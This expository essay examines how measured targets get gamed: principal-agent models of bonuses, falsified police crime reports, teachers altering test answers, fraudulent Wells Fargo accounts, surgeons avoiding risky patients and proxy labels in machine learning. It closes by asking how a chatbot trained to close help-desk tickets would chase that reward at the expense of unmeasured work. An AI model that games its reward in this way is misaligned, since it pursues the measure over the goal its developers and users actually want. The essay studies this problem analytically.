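Suppose C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, rσ₁² = 0.5, and a unit of effort on tickets is worth one dollar to the company (B₁ = 1). The best bonus then depends on how strongly the tasks compete and how much prevention is worth.

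| Situation | C₁₂ | B₂ | Best bonus α₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks don't compete | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The tasks compete strongly | 0.8 | 1 | 0.17 |
| They compete, and prevention is worth more | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.17 |
| Each task makes the other easier | −0.8 | 1 | 1.53 |

When the tasks don't compete, the company should pay the technician 67 cents of every dollar that her effort on tickets brings in, holding back the rest only because of risk. When they compete strongly, each extra unit of effort on tickets removes 0.8 units of prevention. The company's net gain is then 20 cents on the dollar, and allowing for risk lowers the best bonus to 17 cents. If clearing tickets makes prevention easier, perhaps because it shows her which instructions confuse people, the bonus should exceed the direct value of the tickets, since it encourages both kinds of work.

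In the second case, removing all the luck from the ticket figures would raise the best bonus only from 17 cents to 20, because the company still wouldn't be measuring prevention work. Where the tasks don't compete, the same improvement would raise the best bonus from 67 cents to a dollar.

The negative bonus in the third case means the company should pay the technician to do less work on tickets, because each unit of that work now displaces prevention worth more than the work itself. In practice, she could collect the money by leaving tickets open. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if workers can always freely lower their measured performance, the best bonus may be zero, even when the task is worth doing and the measure is perfectly reliable.

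Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who finds all her tasks equally tiring and cares only about her total effort. If one task earns a bonus, however small, she puts all her effort into it. This could explain why home-renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial building contracts often include one. A homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to specify. If the job is worthless without them, a flat fee is the best contract even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would nullify a deadline.

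The fixed wage works in this model only because people willingly do some unrewarded work. Kerr also noticed such people, but he called an employer who benefits from them "only a fortunate bystander" and wanted employers to rely more on formal rewards. In the multitask model, a bonus can use up these people's goodwill. An employer who follows Kerr's advice to reward more of the desired behaviour will do harm if she can reward only the part she can count.

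### Why overuse is a puzzle

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model only partly supports Christiano's first claim, that institutions already favour easy-to-measure goals. The model predicts that workers who earn a bonus for one task will neglect the others. But Holmstrom and Milgrom built it to explain why bonuses are so rare. By their reasoning, a well-run company that can count only part of the work should reward that part weakly or not at all.

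A company can also get around the problem by giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. For example, one technician clears the queue for a bonus while a colleague writes instructions on a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this split can be the best arrangement even when both people are equally suited to both jobs. Another option is to restrict what employees do with their time, for example by forbidding private business during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect the strictest rules where performance is hardest to measure, which would explain some of what people dislike about bureaucracies.

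Some evidence suggests that companies do behave like this. Anderson and Schmittlein, whose work Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, studied makers of electronic components that used their own salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. Difficulty in measuring what each person sold was the best predictor that a company would use its own salespeople. Similarly, in fast-food chains, a franchisee paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales as a royalty and kept the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The franchisee owns the future value of the business, so she has a reason to look after it, while a manager on a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down.

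Holmstrom and Milgrom were explaining patterns that other researchers had already found, which is a weaker test of their model than predicting new ones. Still, the patterns count against the idea that companies reward whatever they can count. If some companies do rely too much on a measure, the model needs something more to explain why.

The simplest addition to the model is a manager who forgets the unmeasured task. Suppose the head of the help desk leaves prevention out of the calculation, as if B₂ were zero. With the numbers from the second case, she sets a bonus of 85 cents, five times the right amount. The ticket count rises substantially, but the joint surplus is about 71 cents lower than with no bonus, whereas the best contract would have raised it by about 5 cents. Surrogation, in which people treat a measure as the goal itself, would produce this mistake.

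### Measures that point the wrong way

A technician can also misdirect her effort within a single task. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) found that contracts that pay a worker for something other than what the employer wants generally fall short of the ideal, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. The best contract depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his model, the worker responds to circumstances the employer can't observe, and the flawed measure leads her to work hard at the wrong times.

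For example, suppose the help desk has equal numbers of routine days and outage days, and only the technician knows which kind of day it is. On a routine day, a unit of effort closes three tickets, mostly forgotten passwords, and is worth $1 to the company. On an outage day, a unit closes one ticket and is worth $3, because a whole department can get back to work. Suppose also that the cost of effort, in dollars, is half the square of the number of units. Ideally she would put in one unit on a routine day and three on an outage day.

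A bonus per ticket instead leads her to work harder on routine days than on outage days. The company's best rate is 60 cents a ticket, at which she puts in 1.8 units of effort on routine days and 0.6 on outage days. The surplus averages $0.90 a day, compared with $2.50 if the company could pay directly for value. This loss occurs even though the ticket count is accurate and has no random error.

The example also shows how a careful manager could set the bonus too high. Before the bonus, the technician worked equally hard on both kinds of day, and each closed ticket in the records went with $1 of value on average. The manager therefore pays $1 a ticket. The surplus falls from $0.90 to $0.50 a day, because the bonus moves effort towards the days when tickets are easiest to close and worth least. The old average was accurate, but she needed to know what *additional* tickets would be worth once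 the technician was trying to close more of them. Goodhart's central banks had much the same problem with their monetary aggregates.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) later described performance measures by two properties. *Distortion* is the extent to which a measure rewards the wrong mix of actions, and *risk* is the extent to which luck affects it. The company's annual profit would be a fairly undistorted measure of a technician's work, since it includes the benefit of the faults she prevented, but it is useless for setting her bonus because thousands of other things affect it. The ticket count is more distorted but less risky. It responds quickly and visibly to what she does, so it looks like a good measure to anyone who worries only about luck.

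Baker's analysis explains why an easy measure can do harm, but it doesn't imply that overuse is inevitable, because an employer who understood the distortion would lower the bonus, as in the multitask model. Kerr's insurance company fits the analysis well. Complaints were a real sign of error, but counting them rewarded clerks for making errors in one direction. This is a single anecdote, however, and field studies of gaming offer a better test.

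### Competition for talent

In *Bonus Culture*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) asked whether employers might overuse bonuses even without making a mistake. The workers in their model also have one task that employers can measure and one that employers can't, and the workers do the second out of a sense of duty. Bénabou and Tirole add that some workers are more productive than others at the measurable task, and only the workers know who is more productive.

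Several companies want to hire fast technicians but can't tell which applicants are fast. If they could, they would all set the bonus at the level that gives the best mix of work and compete by offering higher salaries. But a high salary attracts everybody, while a large bonus with a smaller salary appeals mainly to people who expect to close many tickets. So each company raises its bonus to attract fast technicians, and prevention suffers. A company that went back to the bonus that gives the best mix of work would lose its best people to a rival.

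The bonus stops rising when ordinary technicians no longer want to pretend to be fast. Write w(α) for the surplus at a given bonus, α* for the best bonus, α_H for the bonus that fast technicians receive, and Δθ for the extra output of a fast technician who makes the same effort as an ordinary one. In the notation of the help desk, Bénabou and Tirole's condition is

w(α*) − w(α_H) = (B₁ − α_H)Δθ

The right-hand side is what an ordinary technician would gain by taking the fast technician's contract and failing to produce the expected extra output. Her pay falls by only α_HΔθ, and the company bears the rest of the loss. The left-hand side is what she would lose by working under a badly balanced bonus. With the help desk's earlier numbers (C₁₂ = 0.8, B₁ = B₂ = 1), no luck in the count and Δθ = 1, the best bonus is 20 cents. Competition pushes the bonus for fast technicians up to 68 cents and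 destroys 32 cents of surplus for each of them. Ordinary technicians still get 20 cents. With these numbers, the outcome is stable only if at least four in every seven technicians are ordinary.

An employer with no rivals makes the opposite error and sets the bonus for ordinary technicians too low. Fast technicians could always claim to be ordinary, so the employer cuts the bonus in the ordinary contract to make it unattractive to them and avoid overpaying them. If a quarter of the technicians are fast, it pays the ordinary ones a bonus of 8 cents. Averaged over the whole staff, this wastes 1.5 cents of surplus per technician, while full competition wastes 8 cents. In Bénabou and Tirole's general model, too, an intermediate degree of competition is best.

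The same pressure discourages companies from deferring part of a bonus, or taking it back if a decision later turns out badly. In an extension of the model where employers can measure both tasks, but only imperfectly, each company would like to use these long-term incentives more but would lose out by doing so alone. A legal cap on bonuses could restore the best mix of work, unless employers found another way to attract the most productive people. If that substitute were less efficient than a bonus, the cap could leave everyone worse off.

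Several studies support the first half of this argument, that competition for workers leads to more performance pay. Bénabou and Tirole cite Cuñat and Guadalupe, who studied two episodes of deregulation in American banking. In both, competition increased the performance-related part of executives' pay, while the fixed part fell, as the model predicts. There is also evidence that performance pay attracts productive people. When the Safelite Glass Company switched from hourly wages to pay per piece, productivity rose by 44 per cent, and Lazear attributed half of the increase to changes in who joined and who left.

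The second half, that larger bonuses then crowd out work nobody measures, has weaker support. Sandy Weill, a former chief executive of Citigroup, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that bankers had reasoned, "if I don't do it, then the people are going to leave my place". He thought managing risk had become less important at many firms as a result. His account matches the model's mechanism almost exactly, but a former chief executive has good reason to blame competition for what happened. An independent review of Barclays found that the bank had put too much weight on short-term financial results, and linked some of the bank's pay problems to hiring in a highly competitive market.

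In a 2013 survey of American and British financial staff by the law firm Labaton Sucharow, 26 per cent said their employer's pay or bonus plans gave people an incentive to compromise ethical standards or break the law. These opinions about incentives don't show how employees divided their time. Bénabou and Tirole also mention that retractions of scientific articles rose tenfold between 1977 and 2010, while the number of articles grew by 44 per cent. Fierce competition for rewards may have contributed, but so might many other changes in science.

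The theory also depends on how workers differ. When Bénabou and Tirole assumed that workers were equally productive at the measurable task and differed only in their sense of duty, they found that competition did no harm and sometimes helped. Their explanation is therefore most convincing for traders, salespeople and executives, whose measured results vary widely and who can easily change employers. It doesn't explain why a police force with fixed salary scales would pressure its officers to raise the share of crimes solved.

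## What happens when people are held to measured targets?

New York pays its police officers on fixed scales, so nobody earns a bonus when recorded crime falls, but commanders still have a lot to lose. In 1994 the city's police department introduced Compstat, short for "compare statistics". According to Rutgers' review of *The Crime Numbers Game*, a central unit sets numerical targets for reducing crime, and its managers assign credit or blame for the results at regular meetings. At least a third of America's 515 largest police departments have adopted a similar system.

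### Altering the record

*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) examined how far the pressure on commanders had affected crime records. In 2012 the researchers emailed an anonymous survey to 4,069 retired New York officers. Nearly half replied, and the researchers analysed 1,770 of the responses. They asked whether the officers had personal knowledge of anyone changing a crime report to make the numbers look better. Of those who retired before Compstat, 30.3 per cent said yes, compared with 34.5 per cent of those who retired between 1994 and 2001 and 55.5 per cent of those who retired from 2002 onwards.

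Some of them explained how it worked. An officer could split a robbery into a theft and an assault, both misdemeanours that stayed out of the headline figures. Officers recorded stolen goods as "lost property", or lowered their recorded value enough for the crime to count as a minor theft. Some officers told victims they had to come to the station to report a crime.

The survey shows how many officers knew of at least one altered report, not how many reports officers altered. Some may have heard about it from a colleague. Nearly a third of the oldest group knew of altered reports before Compstat existed, so the system can't have started the practice. The middle group felt more pressure than the oldest to bring serious crime down, but also more pressure to report it accurately, and knew of only slightly more manipulation. In the last group, the pressure to cut crime had grown again, while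 the pressure for accuracy had slipped back.

Records from outside the police partly contradict and partly support the police figures. Eterno and colleagues cite city health statistics in which emergency-room visits for assault rose by 90 per cent between 1999 and 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. But Fuller notes in *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* that systematic manipulation seems at odds with the work of the criminologist Franklin Zimring, who checked police figures against death records and insurance claims for stolen cars and found steep falls there too. Much of New York's fall in crime was therefore probably real, and the figures for assault and petty theft are the most suspect.

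The department did have auditors. A committee of former federal prosecutors called their work "robust" and "professional" but listed ways to improve it, as DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reported. An audit in another city shows how much such checks can miss. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Crime Stats Audit* compared the written account of each assault-related incident in a sample from 2012 with the code the police had given it, and found that 3.1 per cent of the codes were wrong. The auditors did not try to verify the written accounts, so they would not have caught an officer who left a knife out of the account or never wrote a report.

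From 1996, Chicago's public school system put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm on a multiple-choice reading test. A school that failed to improve could lose its entire staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt searched pupils' answers to every question from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had tampered with the tests.

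Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating together. If somebody corrects a class's answers, its scores should jump that year and then stall or drop the next, because the children haven't learned anything extra. The answer sheets should also show odd patterns. For instance, fifteen weak pupils might all give the same correct answers to the last and hardest five questions. Either sign can appear by chance, and in most classrooms the two were barely related. But among the classes with the strangest answer sheets, the share whose scores jumped and then stalled or dropped rose steeply. From this excess, they estimated that cheating occurred in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year.

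The true figure is probably higher. When they tested their method by altering real answer sheets, changing six answers for half of a class, they caught the change less than 60 per cent of the time. In 2002 the school system let them retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the normal test, to check their suspicions. The table gives average gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale.

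| Classrooms | Reading gain, normal test | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, normal test | Maths gain, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, ordinary answer sheets | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

The suspected classes lost almost all of their extra gains, while the classes with good teachers kept nearly all of theirs. So the target had rewarded gains whether or not they came from real learning.

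Cheating also increased most where the incentives were strongest. In classes well below average, the probation rule raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, against a base of 1.1 per cent. Classes well above average, which were unlikely to be affected by either rule, showed no significant change. Teachers were most likely to cheat for children just below the national average, whom a few corrected answers could lift above it. However, The Chicago Reporter wrote of an earlier version of the study that cheating explained at most a tenth of the city's test-score gains.

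At the American bank Wells Fargo, the target itself was poor. Branch staff had quotas for selling accounts and cards, because managers believed that customers with many products would stay and bring in more revenue. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2016 consent order, some staff tried to meet the quotas by opening accounts without asking customers, temporarily moving customers' money into them so that they looked genuine, and inventing email addresses to enrol people in online banking. The bank's analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorised. Some of these probably belonged to people who had asked for an account but never used it, so the totals are uncertain.

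The accounts were worth almost nothing to the bank. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred fees, totalling some $2 million, while the penalties in 2016 alone were $185 million. In 2020 another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, brought charges against former executives in which it blamed sales goals it called unreasonable. It alleged that managers checked employees' sales daily or even hourly and dismissed people who fell short.

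### Choosing the patients

A surgeon can improve her figures without falsifying records, by turning away patients who are more likely to die than their records suggest. In December 1990 New York State began to publish each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states also named individual surgeons, either from the start or later. They adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but only using what was in the records. Two patients may both have "diabetes" on file, while the surgeon who examines them can tell that one is much more likely to die.

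*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. Earlier researchers had looked only at people who had the operation, and found that fewer of them died. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can decline to operate on these patients but can't easily influence who has a heart attack, so following the whole group shows what happened to the people they turned away.

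Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, much as the earlier studies had found. But bypass patients had also become healthier, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before the operation, while heart-attack patients as a whole had not. Heart-attack patients received more bypasses, but the whole increase went to those who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients got no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, the main alternative. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4 per cent, and they had more second heart attacks. Their deaths rose significantly in only some versions of the analysis.

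In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Publishing the figures also did some good. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues also stress that they measured at most the first four years, too short a time for weak surgeons to give up the operation or for hospitals to invest in better care. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found a more encouraging response in Pennsylvania. Surgeons who learned something new about their own performance from the report cards responded four times as strongly to that information as to the prospect of profit, evidently because many of them minded being worse than they had thought.

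### Shorter waits in England

In 2000 the English health service had long queues for planned operations. The government set a maximum wait, which it cut from 18 months in 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. It also published each hospital's results and gave hospitals star ratings. Six of the first twelve hospitals to get no stars lost their chief executives, and people called the policy "targets and terror".

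Scotland had much the same health service but did not adopt this policy, so it was a useful comparison. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues found that the share of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland, although the size of the difference depended on which waiting-list data they used. In *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), they also compared English hospitals with one another, partly to separate the effect of the targets from that of increased health service funding. Waits fell, and they found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or sent patients home in worse health.

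Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, agreed that the reported improvements were dramatic. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. But Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours didn't begin until they came through the door. Ambulance services were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and about a third had "corrected" their recorded times. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people lost their sight as a result.

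The two accounts are compatible. Propper and colleagues measured averages across the country, and data on patients' health at discharge don't capture a patient who goes blind while waiting for a follow-up appointment. Bevan and Hood had individual cases and a few audits, so they could show that gaming occurred but not how much of the improvement it accounted for. The government had not set up the regular checks that would have settled this. For planned operations, at least, the comparison with Scotland is strong evidence that some of the improvement was real.

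### Teacher bonuses in India

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomised trial in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on her own pupils' average improvement in maths and language. In another 100, the teachers in each school shared a bonus based on the whole school's improvement, and 100 more schools had no bonus. The payments averaged about 3 per cent of a teacher's annual salary.

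After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st in maths and the 57th in language. They did better on both textbook-style questions and unfamiliar ones that tested understanding. They were also ahead in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonuses.

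Under the multitask model, we might expect teachers to neglect those two subjects. But the model also allows for tasks that make each other easier, which may be what happened here, since a child who can read and do sums gets more out of a science lesson. The teachers were absent as often as before, but reported setting more homework and giving extra classes. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2012) found that children who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus were 0.54 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.52 ahead in science.

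Similar bonuses have done much less elsewhere. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported a randomised trial in Kenya, where scores rose on the exams that counted towards teachers' prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but set no more homework than before.

### Why some targets did more good than others

| Case | Link between target and goal | Cheapest way to game it | Checks | What people stood to lose or gain |
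|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in New York | Good for murder, weaker for assault and theft | Reword a report or don't take one | Internal audits | Commanders' careers |
| Tests in Chicago | Good when nobody cheats | Correct some answers | Few before 2002 | School probation |
| Accounts at Wells Fargo | Poor, since customers may not want the account | Open an account without asking | Weak and internal | Jobs and bonuses |
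| Bypass surgery | Good for a fixed group of patients | Turn down the sickest | The state checked data, not refusals | Reputation |
| Waits in England | Close, since patients want shorter waits | Falsify lists or delay uncounted care | Occasional audits | Chief executives' jobs |
| Bonuses in India | Fairly close | Coach pupils for the test | Outsiders ran the tests | About 3 per cent of pay |

The size of the stakes doesn't by itself explain which targets led to cheating. English chief executives stood to lose their jobs, and waits still fell. In Chicago no elementary school on probation lost its staff during the period, but teachers cheated anyway. High stakes make people look harder for a way to raise the number, and much then depends on which way is easiest. A Chicago teacher could correct a row of answers in minutes, while teaching the same children to read would take her all year. The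 Indian teachers couldn't do this because outsiders gave and marked the tests, so extra lessons were a relatively easy way to earn the bonus. The small stakes probably helped too, because few people will risk their jobs to earn 3 per cent more.

A close link between target and goal is valuable for the same reason. A patient who has waited eleven months stays on the list until somebody operates on him, takes him off it without treatment or falsifies the entry. He wants the operation, and the other two options are risky. By contrast, honest sales at Wells Fargo were hard to make because many customers already had all the accounts they needed.

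Sharp cut-offs make gaming more attractive. In Chicago a few extra correct answers could decide whether a school went on probation, and in England an ambulance that arrived after eight minutes and ten seconds counted as a failure. Above a small minimum, the Indian bonus rose steadily with pupils' average improvement, so a teacher gained little from any one child's mark.

An employer can change some of these conditions. Manheim recommends imagining how people will game a measure before adopting it, and then keeping some details secret, choosing at random what to check, or deciding the exact measure afterwards. But people tend to distrust a score that nobody will explain to them. Jacob and Levitt thought the kind of cheating they detected would be fairly cheap to prevent with proper supervision of tests. Dranove and colleagues suggested judging hospitals on everyone who arrives with a given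 illness rather than everyone who has a given operation, so that a hospital gains nothing by refusing to operate.

None of these measures prevents every way of gaming the tests. Jacob and Levitt mention research showing that some schools served more calories on test days, and that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing.

### What held people back

Most people seem to have done little gaming, even where it was easy and brought real rewards. Jacob and Levitt found no sign of tampering in about 95 per cent of Chicago classrooms in a given year, although their method misses milder cases.

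Effort is part of the explanation. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classrooms that combined two grades, probably because the teacher had to deal with two versions of the test, each with different answers. If so, a little extra trouble was enough to put people off. People also have to repeat the work each time they cheat. A banker who opens one false account has to fill in the forms again for the next, so it took thousands of employees several years to produce Wells Fargo's totals.

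Conscience also matters, but some people have more of it than others. Bevan and Hood distinguish people who would report their own failings unprompted, people who try honestly to meet a target, people who game it when they can, and a few who would wreck the system for their own ends. They argue that a target works well only if the first two groups are large or somebody is watching the others. The surgeons in Kolstad's study worked harder to improve their results than money alone could explain. Yet other surgeons with the same training turned away patients who needed an operation, perhaps telling themselves it was too risky. Conscience restrains people less when they can describe gaming as prudence, or when everyone around them is doing it.

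Finally, people who game a target may get caught. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, argues that most human institutions are open enough to scrutiny that people who tamper with measurements risk exposure, and gives Compstat as an example. But those who expose gaming can suffer for it, and exposure can take a long time. In its 2020 settlement with Wells Fargo, the US Department of Justice said that senior managers had known of gaming as early as 2002, fourteen years before the first large penalties.

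In New York, police supervisors at roll call told entire shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come back to the station. The supervisors could hardly change the figures without giving such instructions, which every officer in the room heard. One of them, Adrian Schoolcraft, was secretly recording. According to Morganteen (2013), he suffered retribution for trying to expose the practice, but press coverage of his tapes helped bring about the prosecutors' review.

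## Why do machine-learning systems inherit the numbers an institution already keeps?

New York's police supervisors told people to game the count. A company that trains a chatbot to close tickets can get the same result just by choosing the number that training will raise, and it often makes that choice early and for practical reasons.

### From an aim to a column in a database

The head of the help desk wants a program that solves employees' problems, but a data scientist can't train one on that goal as stated. In a very common kind of training, she gives the program many past cases. Each has a *label*, the recorded outcome the program has to predict, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. If she trains on a reward signal instead, she needs a procedure that can score every new attempt. Either way, she needs many outcomes in the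 same form.

Suppose the desk has 200,000 old tickets, each with a closing time but no record of whether the repair lasted. Phoning employees to find out, at five minutes a call, would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about nine years of one person's work, and many would have forgotten. So the data scientist uses the closing times. The desk has them partly because a finance director once wanted figures she could compare, and she may not have considered their use in a chatbot.

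*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes the step of translating the goal of a business or policy problem into numerical data. In its example, a lender interested in "creditworthiness" predicts the chance that a borrower will miss a payment. Clicks on a thumbs-up button, as in ChatGPT, are another label that a company can collect easily.

### The car-finance project

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, watched a team make this choice. For six months in 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American internet company that they call DataVector. One of its subsidiaries, "CarCorp", collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

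His colleagues disagreed about what made a good lead. Some looked at the person's salary, and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Eventually they agreed that a good lead was somebody the dealer could finance. The data scientists could have trained a model on dealers' past decisions, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting these decisions. Meanwhile, everyone looked for something they could predict from the data they had.

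CarCorp had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads. These were only ranges, such as 476–525, because the law required a person's consent to look up their exact score. Different suppliers also used different ranges. The business analysts pointed out that, in the trade's experience, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting finance. Using 500 as the cutoff spared the data scientist much of the work of reconciling the ranges. The project's goal was now to predict whether a person's credit score was above 500.

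Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get finance, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each step was reasonable, and the last, using the score, was largely determined by the available data. Nobody openly discussed the ethics, although the change could have greatly affected applicants. A model of dealers' decisions would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to lend. Under the threshold, somebody with a score of 480 might never have reached a dealer, even if dealers had lent to such people before. But the threshold might also have helped some applicants by encouraging dealers to consider people unlike those they usually financed.

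The model did little better than a coin toss. Free data from the tax authority didn't help, and the team decided against buying better data because it couldn't tell whether the data would be useful before paying for it. The company halted the project, so the threshold never affected anybody. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another, which was the latest version of the problem, and no longer mentioned the quality of leads.

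Passi and Barocas selected this project because it made the choices easy to see, but they noticed similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

### Predicting cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

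Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used tool and, unusually, could see its inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

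At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the tool predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059, so checking the tool's accuracy by race would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons why Black patients got less care, including transport, work, mistrust and discrimination.

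Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to show how large the gap was. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A better algorithm probably could not raise it as far, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the tool had to predict.

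They also trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
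| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A model that predicted illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients among the patients it ranked highest. It was better at finding sick patients but somewhat worse at finding expensive ones.

In a lecture, Mullainathan (2021), one of the researchers, called the choice of label the immediate cause of the bias and asked why the developers had chosen cost rather than health. Cost was an understandable choice because insurance claims record it well and are readily available, and because saving money was part of the programme's purpose. It was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

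The doctors could use their own judgement, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent the researchers would have expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

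This repair was fairly easy because the health systems already had better numbers on file. The help desk has no better numbers to switch to. Even the better label is something an institution happens to record, and a count of diagnoses will miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. None of the labels measures how much a patient would gain from the extra help, so health systems assume that the neediest patients gain most.

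Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, whose title adapts Kerr's, conclude that an algorithm trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it widely. They consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others. One reason, according to Passi and Barocas, is that developers usually test a model on more data from the same records. A model that uses arrests as a proxy for crime can therefore score perfectly by predicting arrests, even if the police arrest some groups too often. Developers can reduce this risk by checking whether the label also predicts related outcomes, as *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recommends.

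### A contract without a worker

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward in training to an employment contract. Economists have long accepted that nobody can write a complete contract, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify every fact. Developers have much the same difficulties with rewards, and the paper concludes that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

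One lesson drawn from Holmstrom and Milgrom is that a developer may do better to reward a measurable task weakly or not at all. For instance, a developer can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is hard. A strong reward for arriving quickly could make the car less likely to let them in.

The help desk's contract shows which parts of the multitask model carry over to a trained system.

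| Part of the contract | For a technician | For a chatbot in training |
|---|---|---|
| Salary (β) | Persuades her to take the job | Has no equivalent |
| Dislike of risk (r) | Makes a large bonus expensive | Has no equivalent, though luck in the scores slows learning |
| Cost of effort (C) | Fatigue and lost time | No fatigue, but the company pays for computing |
| Competition between tasks (C₁₂) | Both need her time and attention | Remains, because both depend on the same parameters |
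| Value of uncounted work (B₂) | Missing from the bonus | Missing from the reward |
| Willing, unrewarded work | Often a good deal | Whatever habits earlier training produced |

Most of the terms that disappear are ones that kept the bonus small or limited its effect. An employer who distrusts a measure can pay a small bonus, which the technician weighs against her fatigue and her interest in the rest of the job. But if a chatbot's only reward is α for each closed ticket, the behaviour that earns the most when α is 1 also earns the most when α is 0.1, so making the reward smaller doesn't change which behaviour training favours. To get the effect of a weak bonus, the developers have to add something that competes with the reward, such as a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, or stop training early.

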